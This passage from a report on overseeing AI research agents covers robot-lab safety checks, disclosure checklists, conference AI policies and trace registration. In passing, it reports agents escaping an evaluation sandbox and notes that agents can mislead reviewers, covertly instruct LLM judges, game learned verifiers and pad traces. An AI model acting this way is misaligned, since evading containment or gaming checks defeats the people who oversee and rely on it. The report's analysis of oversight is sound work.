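The simplest protection is to have a person approve each physical step. A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day, so if each took five minutes to approve, a chemist would spend an hour and three quarters a day on approvals. The delay would be a much bigger problem than the workload. If requests arrived evenly around the clock and the chemist answered them only from nine to five on weekdays, the average wait would be about 15 hours, compared with the four hours that A-Lab kept each sample at full temperature.

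Approving experiments in groups would save most of that time. A chemist could review all 57 targets in under five hours before the run started and set a maximum temperature and quantity for each. The agent would then need permission only for experiments outside those limits. This may also be safer, because someone who approves 20 harmless experiments every day is likely to stop reading them closely. However, the chemist would have to anticipate what could go wrong before seeing any results.

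Equipment can enforce some limits without a person. A separate switch can cut the power to a furnace above a set temperature, and a dispenser can hold too little of an ingredient to cause a serious accident. These limits cause almost no delay, but they rule out some useful experiments. A-Lab failed to make 17 compounds, 11 of them because of slow reactions, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest higher temperatures as one remedy. People obtained two more compounds by regrinding samples and heating them further, which a strict temperature limit might have prevented.

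A laboratory can also restrict what the agent may make or buy. A-Lab's researchers excluded mercury, arsenic and seven radioactive elements before the robots started, so this check took no time during the run. They also allowed only ingredients that are stable in air, which sometimes forced A-Lab to use less promising reactions.

When an agent orders its own materials, the laboratory or the supplier can check each order against a list of hazardous substances and hold any match for a person to review. Most orders would pass immediately, but one held order delays the whole experiment. If 2% of orders need a three-day review, about 10% of experiments with five separately ordered ingredients will be late. A list can also miss a dangerous compound that nobody has added to it, and *onepot-Bench 0* found a similar weakness in some models. Experts would have to review unfamiliar compounds, which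 takes longer than checking a name.

None of these checks should depend on software that the agent can change. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation left the environment meant to isolate them, so laboratories should not assume that containment will hold. A-Lab keeps its instruments on a local network and connects only the control computer to the internet. This gives outsiders fewer ways in, but the isolation depends on that one computer. A physical temperature switch would still work if the computer failed.

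It would also work if the agent was wrong about what was in the furnace. A rule such as "never heat this compound above 400 degrees" protects people only if the software identifies the compound correctly. If the software relies on the same kind of automated analysis that A-Lab used, a mistake could let a dangerous experiment pass the safety check, and a chemist who used that analysis to approve the experiment would have the same wrong information.

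## Disclosure: what developers release and what venues require

A chemist who approves an experiment needs information beyond the agent's own analysis. So do reviewers of a finished study, who depend on what its authors release. Ding and colleagues examined what developers of research agents had made public by mid-2026 and turned their findings into a checklist for reviewers.

### Code without traces

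They searched several databases for work from 2023 to June 2026 and added a few older or laboratory-based systems by hand for comparison. After removing duplicates, they had 125 works, of which 35 met their definition of a research agent. They coded 26 of these in detail: 24 systems that can run and two studies or position papers. One coder read each paper in full, along with its appendix and any available code, and recorded what a reviewer could inspect.

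Of the 24 systems, 20 (83%) release their code, though Ding and colleagues did not test whether it runs. Only nine (38%) release random seeds or traces. That figure is generous because either one is enough to count, whereas the checklist itself defines a trace as a seed together with the prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct a run. Only two systems release both seeds and traces. One is the original AI Scientist, whereas The AI Scientist-v2 releases traces without seeds. Only nine systems (38%) report how they checked that an idea was new. All nine used automated literature searches, and Ding and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had independently tested whether these checks are reliable.

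A second coder repeated part of the coding for ten systems. The two agreed 90% of the time on released materials, but only 60% on novelty checks, 60% on how the system selected its results and 50% on its level of autonomy. The second coder saw only the abstracts, so these disagreements do not show that the first coder was wrong. The 90% is also hard to interpret, because Ding and colleagues write that abstracts rarely mention code or traces, and someone who read only abstracts should have missed most of them. Still, a few coding errors would not close the gap between 20 systems and nine.

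A disclosed procedure can still be unsound. The AI Scientist-v2 is one of the 16 systems that disclose how they select results, but Luo and colleagues found that its selection depends on test scores. They could test this because its code was public.

### From formal proof to a model's opinion

The field determines which checks a reviewer can run on released material. Ding and colleagues rank eight kinds of check by how hard each is for an agent to pass without being right.

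| Rank | Check | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof checker verifies every step | Theorem proving |
| 2 | A program runs against tests or held-out data | Coding agents |
| 3 | A physical measurement or simulation | Robot laboratories |
| 4 | A source supports the claim | Literature reviews |
| 5 | A stand-in score, such as a learned reward | Agents that keep improving a metric |
| 6 | A human expert's judgement | People working with agents |
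| 7 | Agreement between agents, or their logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | The model's own judgement | LLM judges |

An agent can mislead a person or covertly give instructions to an LLM judge, but neither method will make a proof checker accept an invalid step. However, a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

One system can use several of these checks. A chip-design agent, for example, may submit its circuit to an automatic test while a model judges the layout. Even a high-ranking check can support a wrong conclusion. The accuracy figures in the arithmetic study came from running a program, and A-Lab's disputed identifications came from physical measurements.

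The middle of the ranking is less convincing. The survey's main text puts learned verifiers fifth because agents can game them, but its appendix lists them under the second rank. Tracing a claim to its source is also probably not always a better check than asking an expert. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' numbers were traceable, but it took specialists to see that the conclusions went too far. The ranking measures how well a check resists manipulation, not how many kinds of error it can find.

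Most developers rely on the lower-ranked kinds of evaluation. In 16 of the 26 coded works, a language model acted as reviewer, and only two works included a test in a laboratory or in real use. Nine systems feed their results back into the next step, but only one of them, the 2020 materials platform CAMEO, uses an outside measurement to decide what happens next.

### Eight disclosures and the errors they expose

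The checklist has five items that Ding and colleagues measured and three that they propose.

| Disclosure | Error it would expose | Minimum evidence | Systems that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | Human work presented as the agent's | A list of the points | 88% |
| Code | A result that nobody can rerun | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or traces | A run that nobody can reconstruct | Material for repeating the run | 38% |
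| Novelty check | An old idea presented as new | The method and an independently checked sample | 38% |
| Attempts and selection | The best of many results presented as typical | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Origin of the baseline | A comparison with a weak alternative | The source and the tuning budget | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | A reviewer separate from the generator | Not measured |
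| Hypotheses registered in advance | A problem or hypothesis chosen to suit the results | A dated registration | Not measured |

Ding and colleagues accept a link to a repository as evidence only if it comes with the environment, scripts and data needed to rerun the result. They do not count a screenshot or a selected excerpt as a trace.

The checklist omits invented references and hazardous uses, both of which the survey lists as problems elsewhere. It also has no separate item for the cost of a run, although the survey argues at length that a gain means little if one method had a much larger budget.

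### The checklist applied to one submission

Suppose an agent submits a paper on a new way to train a network that classifies photographs of skin. The method averages 84.0% accuracy over three random seeds, compared with 82.5% for an existing method. The authors supply working code, the data and the traces of the three runs. They state that a person chose the topic, that the agent tried 12 versions and picked one using validation data, and that the baseline used its default settings. The agent searched a database for similar ideas, nobody registered a hypothesis, and the model that wrote the paper also reviewed it.

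A reviewer could rerun the code, confirm the 84.0% and check whether photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test data. The traces would show whether a person intervened during the three runs, but not what people did beforehand. The reviewer would also see that the agent tried 12 versions of its own method and only one of the baseline. Some of the gain may therefore come from tuning, and measuring how much would take further experiments.

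The novelty check is harder to assess because an earlier paper might describe the same idea in different words, and the reviewer could miss it even after repeating the search and reading the closest papers. The model's review of its own paper adds almost nothing. Without a registered hypothesis, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent planned to compare accuracy or chose that measure after looking at several.

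The reviewer also cannot tell whether the agent ran only three seeds. Suppose it ran ten, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds, and the authors reported the best three. The average of the best three out of ten lies about 1.07 standard deviations above the true average, so leaving out the other seven would account for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point gain. Every trace would be genuine, and a rerun with the same seeds would give 84.0% again. New seeds would probably bring the average down to about 82.9%, but the reviewer would have to pay for the runs.

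### What conferences require

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires submissions to its 2027 conference to include a section on AI use. Authors must disclose whether they used AI for tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, generating synthetic data or interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosure for other tasks, such as drafting text, suggesting experimental parameters and writing code. The boundary is unclear because implementing a method usually means writing code. Authors are responsible for a model's errors. A substantial falsehood produced by a model counts as their own ethics violation and may lead to rejection without review.

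ICLR encourages authors to submit code and recommends a reproducibility statement, but reviewers do not have to look at the code. ICLR does not ask for traces or the number of runs in either its policy or its author guidelines. The skin paper could therefore have met the disclosure rules with a paragraph about AI use and left out nearly everything that made it possible to check.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has changed its rules more radically for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC accepts only human authors, who are fully responsible for the contents. Authors must disclose substantive AI use, but not its use for minor corrections to their own prose. No author may submit more than five papers, and the organisers publish all submissions with the authors' names.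 STOC suggests a separate "AI methodology" paragraph but does not require one.

STOC also requires each submission to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible author explains the work. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A good talk is some evidence that a person understands the proofs, though weaker than a live talk, because authors may prepare the video with AI and nobody can ask questions. For an experimental paper, a video would reveal little about whether the experiment ran as described.

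STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or roughly six to eight hours per person if the 99 committee members divided the videos equally.

Other conferences also hold people responsible. ITCS, another theory conference, restricts authorship to humans. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose substantive uses and take full responsibility. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) sets out the new policy and describes it as closer to the authorship policy of the ACM, the computing society behind the conference. SIGCSE TS, another ACM conference, quotes a passage from the same ACM policy in its *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*. That passage sets expectations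 for responsible use instead of asking authors to disclose every use. Authors at different ACM conferences may therefore get different impressions of how much they must disclose.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as first author, used AI reviewers and asked for a statement of how much AI had contributed to each stage of the work. These rules make the agent's role visible, but someone still has to answer for the errors. Journals, by contrast, have mostly excluded AI systems from authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has done so since 2023 and asks authors to disclose any use of AI.

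### Submission limits and honest reporting

Preprint servers have less opportunity than conferences to check experiments. The largest, arXiv, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in the same month two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a limit on how much each person can submit from 1 October, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit is two submissions a month (Gooding, 2026). Authors may still use AI as a tool.

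Conferences have similar limits. AISTATS allows 12 papers per author, ICLR 20 and CVPR 25. ICLR also limits each author to one paper on which no author has published enough to serve as a reviewer. About 20% of its 2026 submissions were of this kind. The organisers acknowledge that established researchers may now lend their names to work they did not do, which would undermine the rule that authors are responsible for their papers.

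These limits save reviewers' time but do not make any paper easier to check. They may also encourage selection. If an agent writes 20 papers and its developer can submit two, the developer will probably submit the two with the most impressive results.

Rules about AI use also depend on honest reporting. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, organisers prohibited some reviewers from using language models. In a later survey, 22.5% of respondents in this group admitted using one anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, and authors may behave differently from reviewers, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on self-reports.

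*AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) warns that reviewers may see AI use as a sign of less effort or independence, which gives authors a reason not to disclose it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures and that researchers should treat them as part of the work. The essay's own disclosure names the model and four tasks, including a search for legal precedents. This is more informative than a general statement that AI assisted the author, but readers still have to trust that the list is complete.

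### Traxia: publishing with mandatory traces

Some of this trust would be unnecessary if every paper came with a full record. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing system for research agents that would require one. Parts of a prototype exist, but there are no test results yet.

Each paper would contain a list of claims, the agent's confidence in each claim, and a trace of its reasoning. Every step in the trace has to state its premises, the rule of inference and the conclusion. The agent signs the paper with a cryptographic key, and its registration names a human researcher. Readers also see a score:

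score = 0.40 · c + 0.35 · r + 0.25 · t

Here c is the agent's average confidence in its claims, r is the weighted share of replications that succeeded (0.5 if nobody has attempted one), and t is the share of claims with a complete trace.

This formula rewards overconfidence. With complete traces, a paper that nobody has replicated would score about 0.82 if its agent was 98% confident, which is higher than the 0.80 for a paper that passed every replication but whose agent was only 50% confident.

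A complete trace can also leave a gap in the argument. Dogah's example, a study of social media and depression among students in Ghana, gets the full score for its trace. One of its claims concerns students who spend more than four hours a day on social media and score at least 10 on a depression questionnaire, but none of the four steps in the trace mentions either threshold. Dogah also warns that agents could pad their traces with empty steps to raise the score. In Traxia, other agents would check for this.

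Traxia makes it hard to delete records unnoticed. Each entry in the history of an agent or of a paper's replications includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone removes or changes an entry, the later codes no longer match. But the codes cannot reveal something that nobody recorded, and Dogah leaves deliberate omissions at registration as an open problem.

### The costs of reading and storing traces

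STOC's explanation of its policies puts the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000. Spending two hours reviewing the trace of each one would take 120,000 hours, or about 67 years of full-time work. A venue could instead have people read a random sample of traces and have software search them all, since Luo and colleagues' LLM judge was much more accurate when given both traces and code. If people read 5% of the traces, an author who hides something in four papers has about a 19% chance of having at least one audited. That might deter authors if the penalty is serious.

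Some traces are unsuitable for publication because they may contain patients' records, a company's private instructions or a method for making a toxin. Authors could deposit such a trace with the venue and publish only its hash. An approved reviewer could then read the trace and use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. Confidentiality might still prevent the reviewer from giving the trace to an AI auditor. STOC publishes its submissions partly to avoid this confidentiality problem when reviewers use language models.

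### Registering runs before they start

Other people can detect an unreported run only if they have evidence that it started. The execution environment could provide this evidence by recording the code version, data, seed and any hypothesis in an outside register before each run. It would add the outcome afterwards, even if the program crashed. For the skin paper, the register would show ten seeds where the paper reported three. A reviewer could ask about the other seven without reading any traces.

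An agent could still run experiments on a computer not connected to the register. Bills from the computing provider would help reveal this. If the provider charged for 1,000 hours and the registered runs accounted for 400, the authors would have to explain the other 600. A venue or data owner could also keep the test data on a separate server that records every request for a score. Wen and colleagues have already scored their agents' predictions with a remote program, so this is technically feasible for some kinds of research.

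Registering hypotheses in advance makes failed predictions visible too. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*, studied 139 public code repositories related to research agents. Before they examined a new batch of 25, they recorded six patterns they expected and, for each, an observation that would count against it. By their main count, none of the six observations occurred. However, other evidence contradicted the original version of one pattern, and a related prediction about another failed. Because they had recorded all six in advance, they could not quietly drop these two. The batch only weakly supports the other four, since an observation that occurs in one repository in 20 would be absent from a batch of 25 about 28% of the time.

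Advance registration could burden exploratory work, where an agent may start hundreds of small runs and change its plan after each one. Registering runs automatically would avoid most of this work. The agent would need to write a hypothesis only for the runs it plans to present as tests, and the paper would label its other findings as exploratory.
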